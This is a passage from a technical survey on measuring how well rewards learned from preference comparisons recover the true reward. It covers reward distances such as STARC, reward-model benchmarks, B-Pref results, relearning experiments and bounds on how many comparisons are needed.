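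DARD is meaningful only while the environment's dynamics stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly equal rewards, as when a robot moves a tiny distance per step and its reward is its distance from a goal. Canonicalisation removes what those steps have in common, leaving little except the network's noise. DARD also doesn't help with the delivery robot, where it gives the same distances as EPIC because route 10 is possible, just untried.

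### STARC: measuring against what the agent can control

Suppose that at every step a coin toss adds 100 to the reward or subtracts 100 from it, whatever the agent does, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. The true reward adds 1 for the left-hand button and 0 for the right-hand one, while the learned reward adds 0 for the left and 1 for the right. The coin causes almost all of the variation in both rewards, so the EPIC distance between them is only 0.005 when all combinations of coin toss and button are weighted equally. But the best policy under the learned reward always presses the right-hand button, so it earns none of the true reward that the agent could control.

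This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound, because that bound grows with the overall size of the rewards, here about 100. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be measured relative to the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can get. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on worst-case regret measured this way. It gives no lower bound either, since some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment.

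Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance removes shaping and also averages each action's reward over its possible outcomes, since policies only affect the average. One way of doing both is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. The calculation then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two. In the coin example, the tosses average out and the buttons are left with exactly opposite rewards, so the distance is 2, the maximum for the usual choice of norm. For the delivery robot it is 1.45. An exact STARC calculation includes every possible step, so it can't omit route 10.

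Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from both sides. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ where the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ is at most

$$U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

where J is the expected true return, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove that for some such pair the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with this property can differ from STARC only within constant factors. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

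They then compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for STARC with the same kind of norm, and 0.873 for STARC with another norm. Because the rewards were random, these figures don't show how well the distances handle the particular mistakes of networks fitted to preferences. In larger environments, researchers must estimate the distance from samples, so coverage matters again and the estimates are noisy. On Reacher, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, where it should have been 0, and 1.71 for the true reward's exact negative. Such estimates can rank learned rewards, but their absolute size means little.

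### Ranking whole runs

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares rankings of whole runs instead of single steps. It is a form of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it has the same weaknesses as accuracy. If each of the delivery robot's ten runs repeats a different route, its learned reward scores 0.6. A reward that keeps the best route first but reverses the order of the others scores −0.6.

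Comparing rewards over whole runs removes most of the effect of shaping, provided that all the runs start in the same state. When Gleave and colleagues tested a similar measure, the correlation between returns, with varying starting states, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoids this problem by scoring its learned rewards on 500 runs that share a starting state. The runs come from an agent at successive stages of training on the true reward, so they range from clumsy to competent, but they don't necessarily include the behaviour that a mistaken reward would encourage.

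Unlike EPIC, DARD and STARC, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can be computed from a person's preferences without a true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match one expert's preferences. All 11 saw the returns their weights gave each pair of runs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups were very small.

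The same researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective. Counts of pairs have no useful gradient, so their version, Soft-TAC, replaces them with a smooth curve and minimises

$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha(\hat G(A) - \hat G(B))\big)\big]$$

where y is 1 if the judge preferred A and −1 if the judge preferred B, and α sets how sharp the curve is. The main difference from cross-entropy is in how the loss treats pairs that the network gets badly wrong. If the network puts the losing run ahead by 3, cross-entropy pushes the two returns together with a force of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. With α = 1, Soft-TAC pushes with a force of 0.01. It all but gives up on the pair, which helps if the label was a mistake and hurts if the network was wrong.

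Muslimani and colleagues compared the two losses using human preferences.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

No difference between the losses was statistically significant, though the one on Reacher came close (p = 0.055). Agents trained on rewards learned with either loss did far worse than agents trained on the environment's own reward, so changing the loss didn't solve the recovery problem. Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the labels came from lap times and the learner had to set only the weight for progress along the track. Cross-entropy set this weight to only 0.5 because of pairs that the reward could not order correctly, while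 Soft-TAC set it to 7. Laps averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy.

### Accuracy benchmarks for language models

For language models, the learned reward is usually called a reward model and scores a whole response. Developers choose between reward models largely by accuracy on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should rate every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model at the time scored 84%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower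 than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues tested whether these benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They first used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked responses. They then used 17 reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but all reward models scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained, or fitted to different kinds of prompts.

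Best-of-N is an easier case than training because the language model doesn't change. It keeps producing the same sort of responses, and the reward model only has to rank them. Training moves the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, much as the delivery robot moves towards route 10.

Other studies also find that benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench's scores and training results among top reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models produced better chat models, but that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably do so. Its smallest reward model tended to push the language model towards longer answers. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models of comparable benchmark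 accuracy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in one and its performance collapsed in the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, predicts training results better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, but its rank correlation with those results is only 0.37. The reported coefficients are consistent with a ranking of six models, so they are probably very uncertain.

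Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training a language model can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Training makes responses that score above the language model's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the likely responses all score nearly the same, the language model changes slowly. The speed of training therefore depends on the variance of the scores across the language model's own responses, which accuracy does not measure.

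In their main experiment, a strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to its preferences and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is due in large part to the sixth model, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow to train on. Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of training results, but averaging it with variance gave a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, some of the fitted rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the fitted rewards and sometimes fell. Results from a short training run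 are therefore a poor test of whether a fitted reward matches the true one.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and prove that some errors help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the language model initially writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one. Trained on the true reward, the model first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. Trained on a learned reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, it moves directly to the best one. They also prove that an error on a response the model almost never writes has little effect over a limited period of training. For example, overrating route 10 is harmless if the robot is very unlikely to try it, but that probability must be exponentially smaller for longer training.

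They used this to build a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking when the overrated response still scores below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to responses that the language model rarely writes did not consistently improve the predictions, which suggests that errors on rare responses were not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain poorly in these runs.

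## What benchmark environments show

Researchers who learn rewards for simulated robots usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and reporting the agent's return under the true reward. This score is easy to understand and to compare between papers. However, it depends on the learning algorithm and the agent's luck in exploring as well as on the learned reward, and it can change completely if the researcher scores a different agent.

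### The B-Pref tasks

B-Pref has four tasks. In Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged or four-legged robot learns to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from Meta-World, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps a puck into a hole. Lee and colleagues kept the conditions favourable by giving the agent exact measurements instead of camera images and using a true reward that gives credit for progress at every step instead of only at the end. The judge is a simulated teacher, either a perfect one or one of five imperfect ones that, for example, make random mistakes or skip some queries.

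The query budget is 500 to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. The arm-task budgets are practical only because a program answers the queries. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, one person made 1,064 comparisons of drone flight clips in 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the computer's training time. At that pace, 20,000 comparisons would take about 89 hours.

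Lee and colleagues report success rate on the arm tasks and normalised return on the walking tasks, which is the agent's true return as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. They tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the agent with PPO. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, and PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially the arm tasks. Both often did badly when the teacher gave wrong labels.

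Merk and colleagues later reran PrefPPO on Walker-walk, a simple walking task, with B-Pref's settings and 1,000 correctly labelled simulated comparisons. Its average true return over three runs peaked at 719, which is 77% of the 931 reached by PPO trained on the true reward. Their own method, REC, which accounts for disagreement between several reward networks, reached 815, or 88%.

### Offline results on the same kinds of task

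Offline scores vary much more. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including both of B-Pref's walking tasks. The stored behaviour came from agents that had sought out unfamiliar states without trying to do any particular task. Each method could use 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher.

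Three of the methods fit a reward and then train an agent on it, while two adjust the policy directly to match the preferences. The sixth, Yang and colleagues' own, first uses the unlabelled behaviour to learn which future states different policies lead to, then uses the comparisons to select and refine a policy. The last column of the table gives the best result from five methods that received 10,000 true reward values instead of comparisons. The highest possible return on each task is 1,000.

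| Task | Fit a reward (3 methods) | Adjust the policy directly (2 methods) | Yang and colleagues' method | Best with true reward values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 199–215 | 218–220 | 962 | 891 |
| Walker-run | 89–96 | 92–94 | 504 | 444 |
| Quadruped-walk | 284–421 | 194–399 | 944 | 604 |
| Quadruped-stand | 524–918 | 458–780 | 991 | 855 |
| Point mass, top-left goal | 161–558 | 52–60 | 927 | 945 |
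| Point mass, bottom-right goal | 47–78 | 5–6 | 6 | 236 |

On Walker-walk, the methods that fit a reward earned about a fifth of the possible return, but the two methods that fit no reward did equally badly. Much of the problem therefore probably lies in learning to walk from such unpromising data rather than in recovering the reward. On the bottom-right goal, where a moving point has to reach one corner of a square, even true reward values gave a score of only 236. The stored behaviour rarely reaches that corner.

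The last column isn't an upper limit either. The methods in it derive a policy from the reward values without further training, whereas Yang and colleagues' method keeps training on the task. That extra training probably explains why their method scored 889 on Quadruped-walk, compared with 604 for the methods in the last column, even when its comparisons covered only 10,000 steps of behaviour. The advantage can't come from better labels, because a comparison contains less information than a list of reward values.

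Yang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the fitted reward more clearly by taking one pretrained model and choosing its policy using either true reward values or values from a fitted Bradley–Terry reward. On Walker-run and on Walker-flip, where the robot has to turn somersaults, the fitted reward led to substantially lower true returns. Its values bunched in the middle of the range and did not follow the true reward closely. Bunching that only shrank the scale would be harmless, so the damage must come from the rewards' order or relative spacing.

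The method with the highest scores in the table never trains a separate reward network, so those scores are weak evidence about reward recovery. Its comparisons imply a reward, a weighted sum of features learned beforehand, but Yang and colleagues judge the method by its policy. When they added a fitted Bradley–Terry reward to the same training process, the average score over four Quadruped tasks was 714, compared with 847 for their own method.

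They also tried three offline methods on a Meta-World button-pressing task with labels from people. Their own method succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that fits a reward to ranked lists of segments and 50% for one that adjusts the policy directly. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on Meta-World with only ten comparisons. On the Sweep Into task, its method scored 71.6, while four earlier methods, also using ten comparisons, scored between 9.2 and 63.1. On this scale, an agent acting at random normally scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

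B-Pref allows at least a thousand times as many comparisons on this task, but its agents also have to discover how to sweep the puck. In the *OPRIDE* experiments, about 5% of the stored behaviour came from a scripted controller with added noise. The agent could succeed by imitating the right part of the data, and a few comparisons may be enough to identify that part.

Even a constant reward can sometimes produce a good offline agent. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the behaviour in the stored data because they cannot check what would happen elsewhere, so an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere largely imitates the data. To measure this effect, the researchers trained agents on a zero reward and on the true reward with its sign reversed. The four earlier methods in the table all fit a reward to ten comparisons.

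| Meta-World task | Zero reward | True reward reversed | Four earlier methods | *OPRIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 1.8–30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 3.4–89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3–51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8–73.0 | 78.5 |

On Push, all four earlier methods did worse than a reward of zero, so their fitted rewards led the agent away from useful behaviour it would otherwise have copied. *OPRIDE*'s reward did only slightly better than the zero reward. On Soccer, it did only slightly better than a reward that was wrong about every comparison. On Sweep, it scored far above the uninformative rewards, so the ten comparisons did help there. Without the zero-reward score, a reader could mistake *OPRIDE*'s 59.1 on Push for evidence that it had recovered much of the true reward.

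### What normalised return leaves out

In the online setting, a high score has a different weakness. The agent that earned it trained alongside the reward and, like the corridor agent that never visited cell 7, may never encounter the reward's errors. New labels correct only the errors that the agent does encounter.

Suppose a walking robot's reward network wrongly gives a high reward to diving forwards. If the robot starts to dive, the next comparisons will include dives, the teacher will reject them, and refitting the network will lower their reward. But if the robot never dives, the error stays in the network without affecting the score.

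Lee and colleagues plotted some of the learned rewards alongside the true rewards, step by step, over runs on all four tasks and found them reasonably well aligned, apart from their scale. However, the runs came from policies trained with PEBBLE, so the plots covered the kind of behaviour on which the learned reward was most likely to be right. They acknowledge that B-Pref doesn't explore how well a learned reward works when the environment's physics or starting states change.

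Some details of the calculation can also hide failures. Lee and colleagues average the middle half of ten runs, which makes the result less sensitive to luck but means that two complete failures out of ten have no effect on it. Merk and colleagues report the best point in training, which a researcher can find only by consulting the true reward. A useless reward can also have a normalised return above zero. If an untrained agent earned 200 and an agent trained on the true reward earned 1,000, a learned reward that taught the agent nothing would still score 20%.

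The score can also be too low, because an agent that never discovers the behaviour that would earn a high return scores badly even if its learned reward is correct. Merk and colleagues' drone agents often got no further than half a flip, and training on the true reward didn't reliably prevent this.

### Training new agents on the frozen reward

A relearning test freezes a learned reward and trains a new agent on it, which removes the original agent's advantage. Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on rewards learned for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They gave it about half a page and didn't examine what made the failures they saw more or less likely. McKinney and colleagues devoted a study to this question.

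The main experiment used HalfCheetah, where the true reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. It used a version whose observations include the robot's position, so the reward network had all the information needed to compute the true reward. Each reward-learning run collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The simulated teacher followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

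The experiments varied only how long the agent trained between rounds. It trained for 1 million to 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each total, reward learning was run ten times, the ten learned rewards were frozen, and five new agents were trained on each. The new agents started from random policies and used the same learning algorithm as the original agent.

With more training, the original agents' true returns rose while the new agents' fell. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would therefore choose the setting that produced the least useful rewards. Every setting used the same number of labels, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain the difference.

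McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the labelled segments. In an example from the 8-million-step setting, most segments had a high true return because the agent already ran well when they were recorded. In an example from the 1-million-step setting, the returns were spread more evenly from poor to good. The researchers suggest that a reward network trained mostly on good running overfits to it and learns little about the steps between stumbling and running. An agent that starts from a random policy needs guidance on those steps.

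This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because longer training changes the agent's skill, the order in which it learns and the spread of its data together. A more direct test would fit one reward function to segments chosen evenly across the range of returns and another to the same number of segments chosen mostly from the top of that range, with both sets taken from the same runs.

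Two later papers support the idea that label coverage matters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned rewards were reliable on runs like those in their training data but not on unfamiliar runs that the agent produced while exploring. Reward errors on behaviour close to the current policy then misdirected the agent's next updates, so poor coverage can harm the original agent too. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, argue that choosing only queries that match the agent's current behaviour can make its guidance too narrow, so that the reward overfits to early feedback and the agent overestimates how well it will do.

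The HalfCheetah pattern did not appear in a simpler test. In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching one corner, McKinney and colleagues found that longer training didn't noticeably harm new agents, even though the learned reward began to move away from the true one, as measured by EPIC, after 400,000 steps. They suspect that in such a small environment the original agent either finds the best policy for its reward or hardly explores, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

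### The two-room gridworld

In a larger, 20-by-20 grid, McKinney and colleagues showed one way relearning can fail. They divided the grid into an inside room and an outside room, connected by a gap two cells wide. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 across the cells and favours staying inside. The original agent soon learned to stay inside, so the labels often contained little information about the outside room. The learned reward for that room depended mostly on how the network happened to extrapolate.

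With a single reward network, the original agents did well but the new ones were inconsistent. Some did much better than the agent that had trained alongside their reward, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. In the failures, the network had assigned some outside cells a higher reward than anything available inside. The new agents went to those cells, and because the reward was frozen, no further labels could correct it.

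The failures disappeared when the researchers averaged five reward networks. They trained each network on a different random resample of the comparisons and put the outputs on a common scale before averaging them. If one network gives an outside cell a reward of 30 and the other four give it 0, the average is 6, which is less than the 10 available inside, so the cell no longer attracts the agent. All the new agents did at least as well as the original agents. The original agents' own performance hardly changed, so testing only them would have missed the benefit.

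Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes where there are no labels. It would help much less if they all made the same mistake, for example if the same misleading feature predicted the teacher's choices in every resample. The HalfCheetah experiments used a single network, while B-Pref's standard setup averages three, so the HalfCheetah result may not fully apply to B-Pref's methods.

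McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are simple. The HalfCheetah reward, for example, is nearly a linear function of the network's inputs. Relearning also failed in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, but it isn't clear that the cause was the same. Averaging and shorter training between rounds may not help in larger tasks.

### Whether people want what the written reward measures

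Benchmark scoring assumes that the judge's goal is the hand-written reward. This is true by definition when a program uses that reward to answer the comparisons, but it might not be true when a person judges the same behaviour. Merk and colleagues' drone study gives one measurement of the difference.

The task was to fly continuous vertical loops. The hand-written reward increases with speed along a target circle, with penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky control signals. One person compared pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable answers, of which 76 were ties. In the other 924 pairs, the person chose the flight with the higher hand-written reward 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

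Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the limits of hand-written rewards rather than careless labelling. Their data can't fully separate these explanations because there was only one judge. A judge who shared the hand-written reward exactly but chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula would also agree with it on about 61% of pairs whose returns differed by 0.43. Some of the pairs were also harder than average, because the method selects flights on which its reward networks disagree.

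Part of the difference may come from what the judge could see. Merk and colleagues note that a viewer can assess the shape and smoothness of a flight but can't directly perceive thrust commands or rotation speeds, and that the camera angle affects how good a manoeuvre looks. A penalty for jerky control signals protects the hardware, but the video doesn't show those signals. The hand-written reward may therefore include things the person would have cared about if they had been visible.

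The study also measured performance in the usual way, with the hand-written reward generating 1,000 comparisons and scoring the resulting agents.

| Training method | Average best return, three runs | Standard deviation | Share of the score with the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 | 100% |
| REC | 382.4 | 80.8 | 88.4% |
| PrefPPO | 238.9 | 157.5 | 55.2% |

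With only three runs per method and such large standard deviations, the ranking is uncertain. When Merk and colleagues added REC's three components to PrefPPO one at a time, the average rose from 239 to 281, fell to 154 and then rose to 382. Interactions between the components may explain some of this, but chance could explain much of it.

Benchmarks can still test reward recovery despite the 60.7% agreement, since the task is to recover whatever reward the teacher uses. But the agreement does affect what the 88.4% means in practice, because an agent could score higher on this reward and still fly in a way the human judge liked less.

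An agent trained on the human judge's labels learned to fly the loop, and the policy also worked on a real 220-gram drone. The researchers then used human comparisons to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward function. In the human-labelled loop experiment, they assumed that no true reward was available for choosing the final policy, so the person who had given the labels chose it by watching the flights.

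## How much a limited number of comparisons can reveal

A preference label that says which of two segments is better carries at most one bit of information. B-Pref allows at most 2,000 comparisons on its walking tasks, so the labels there carry at most 2,000 bits, about as much as 62 32-bit numbers. In practice they carry less. If the learner already expects one answer with 95% probability, the label adds only 0.29 bits on average. If the judge makes mistakes 27% of the time, it adds at most 0.16 bits about which segment is better. A reward network usually has far more parameters than this much information could determine, so its values also depend on how the network generalises from the compared segments to other inputs.

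### A reward that is accurate everywhere

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, calculate how many comparisons a learner needs to get the whole reward function right, including in places a good agent never visits. Their environment has S states, A actions and runs of H steps, and the reward can change from one step to the next. With a perfect judge, a learner that must choose all its comparisons in advance needs at least H·SA(SA − 1)/2 in the worst case, enough to compare every state-action pair with every other at each step. A learner that chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier answers is in effect sorting the pairs by reward, and needs on the order of H·SA·log₂(SA).

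Ranking the delivery robot's ten routes takes 45 comparisons if they are chosen in advance, or at least 22 if they are chosen one by one. Finding only the best route takes nine. In a 20-by-20 grid with four actions per cell, ranking every cell-action pair takes about 1.28 million comparisons per time step if they are chosen in advance, or at least about 14,700 if they are chosen one by one.

Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out one necessary comparison can cause an error as large as the reward's entire range. For example, if the judge never compares the robot's two best routes with each other, the labels can't show which of them has nearly all the reward. This is a worst case in which the reward of one step implies nothing about the reward of another. A neural network gives similar steps similar rewards, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons it needs but leads to errors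 where similar steps have different true rewards.

With a Bradley–Terry judge, the learner also has to estimate how often the judge prefers one option to the other. If it knew these probabilities exactly, H(SA − 1) comparisons would be enough, or nine for the robot. With ordinary labels it must repeat each comparison, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels. Drago and colleagues find that the most efficient comparisons are between options that are nearly tied. The standard error of an estimated reward difference after n labels is roughly

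$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where p is the probability that the judge picks the better option. A difference of 5 therefore takes about 38 times as many labels to measure as a near tie does, for the same precision. With 100 labels and a difference of 5, there is about an even chance that the judge never picks the worse option, and then the labels put no upper limit on the difference.

But near ties are the hardest pairs to rank. If the true difference in reward is 0.1, the majority of 100 labels favours the wrong option a little over a quarter of the time. Comparisons that are good for measuring the reward's values can therefore be poor for learning its ranking.

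### When the fit converges and the policy still fails

Most users only want a reward that leads to a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study how many labels this takes when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. If θ* is the true list of weights and θ̂ is the list that makes the labels most probable, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

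$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons and Σ summarises how the features differ within the compared pairs. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over those pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on this error. The constant C grows quickly with the range of the rewards, because a comparison is less informative when one option is almost certain to be preferred.

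The average error can be small even when the error on a rare comparison is large. Suppose the judge has compared each of the robot's routes 1 to 9 a thousand times, but has compared route 10 only once, against route 1. Route 10 has a true reward of 0, and there is a 27% chance that the judge picked it. If so, the plain fit raises its reward as high as the limits on the weights allow, perhaps to 20. The robot then takes route 10 and gets 9 less reward an hour, as in the earlier example. The robot's expected loss is therefore about 2.4 an hour, however many more labels the other routes receive.

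Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible with only four actions. In their example, the policy chosen using the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To find the pessimistic policy, the learner calculates each policy's lowest reward under any weights reasonably consistent with the labels, then picks the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

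For the robot, a simple version would subtract 20/√m from the estimated reward of a route with m comparisons. Route 9 then scores 8.4, while route 10 falls from 20 to 0.

Pessimism works only if the data cover the behaviour of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues measure this by

$$\Lambda = \big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,\pi^*(s)) - v\big] \big\rVert$$

where φ gives the features of the best policy's action in each state and v is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. Λ is small if the comparisons often vary the features that distinguish the best action from the reference. The pessimistic policy's loss is then at most about Λ√(d/n), and no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. The data don't need to cover bad behaviour well. But if the best route is the one the judge has seen only once, pessimism may reject it. The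 guarantee then applies only relative to the best policy that the data do cover.

The exact method requires linear rewards. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including penalties for moving away from the starting policy and offline algorithms that are conservative about unfamiliar actions. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't vanish as the number of labels grows, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a network will recover the reward, even with unlimited data.

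### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces held-out accuracy to two properties of a preference dataset. One is the margin, the difference in true reward between two responses. A learned reward orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the difference itself, so it can be less accurate on pairs with large margins and still order them correctly.

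The other property is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the reward on the responses that matter in the test. If the judge had compared routes 1 to 5 only with each other and routes 6 to 9 only with each other, adding 10 to every route in the second group would change no prediction about the labelled pairs. Connectivity would be zero. A few comparisons between the groups would make it positive but small. Formally, it is

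$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

where f and g are any two rewards the network could represent and Δf is the difference that f gives to a pair. A low value means that two candidate rewards can nearly agree on the compared pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like Zhu and colleagues' Σ.

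The accuracy bound combines the two:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least k. The second limits the share of pairs whose estimation error could exceed k. D is a constant, and C_n measures how flexible the network is relative to the number of labels, so it normally falls as labels accumulate. The bound uses whichever k gives the best result.

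For example, suppose D·C_n/λ is 0.01 and 95% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5. Setting k to 0.5 then guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% − 4% = 91%. If connectivity drops to a quarter of that level, the same k guarantees only 79%. The bound assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model; otherwise the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation.

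Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors on 16 artificial items with known scores between −1 and 1. They first replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, which kept the order but widened the smallest margins. Networks trained on the new scores were more accurate, especially with few labels and on the closest pairs. In another test, they kept the scores fixed and changed how often high- and low-scoring items appeared as the rejected response. Strongly favoring either kind of item lowered both connectivity and accuracy. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, because λ describes the hardest reward the network could have to learn, which may not be the actual one.

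They also multiplied all the scores by a constant and chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. Choosing the responses this way improved accuracy when the constant was large. When it was small, the judge's answers were close to random and better connectivity didn't help.

In an experiment on real data, a linear reward was fitted to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Every reward was tested on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, relabelled by a separate reward model.

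| Training data | Main content | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Largely safety | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Answers on Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither factor alone predicts the ranking. SHP has the highest connectivity but smaller margins than UltraFeedback, and comes second. HH-RLHF has almost the same margin as UltraFeedback but much lower connectivity, and its accuracy is 8 points lower. Even together, the factors don't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF, which has higher values of both. Four datasets are also too few for a strong test, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test data. The margins come from the learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown.

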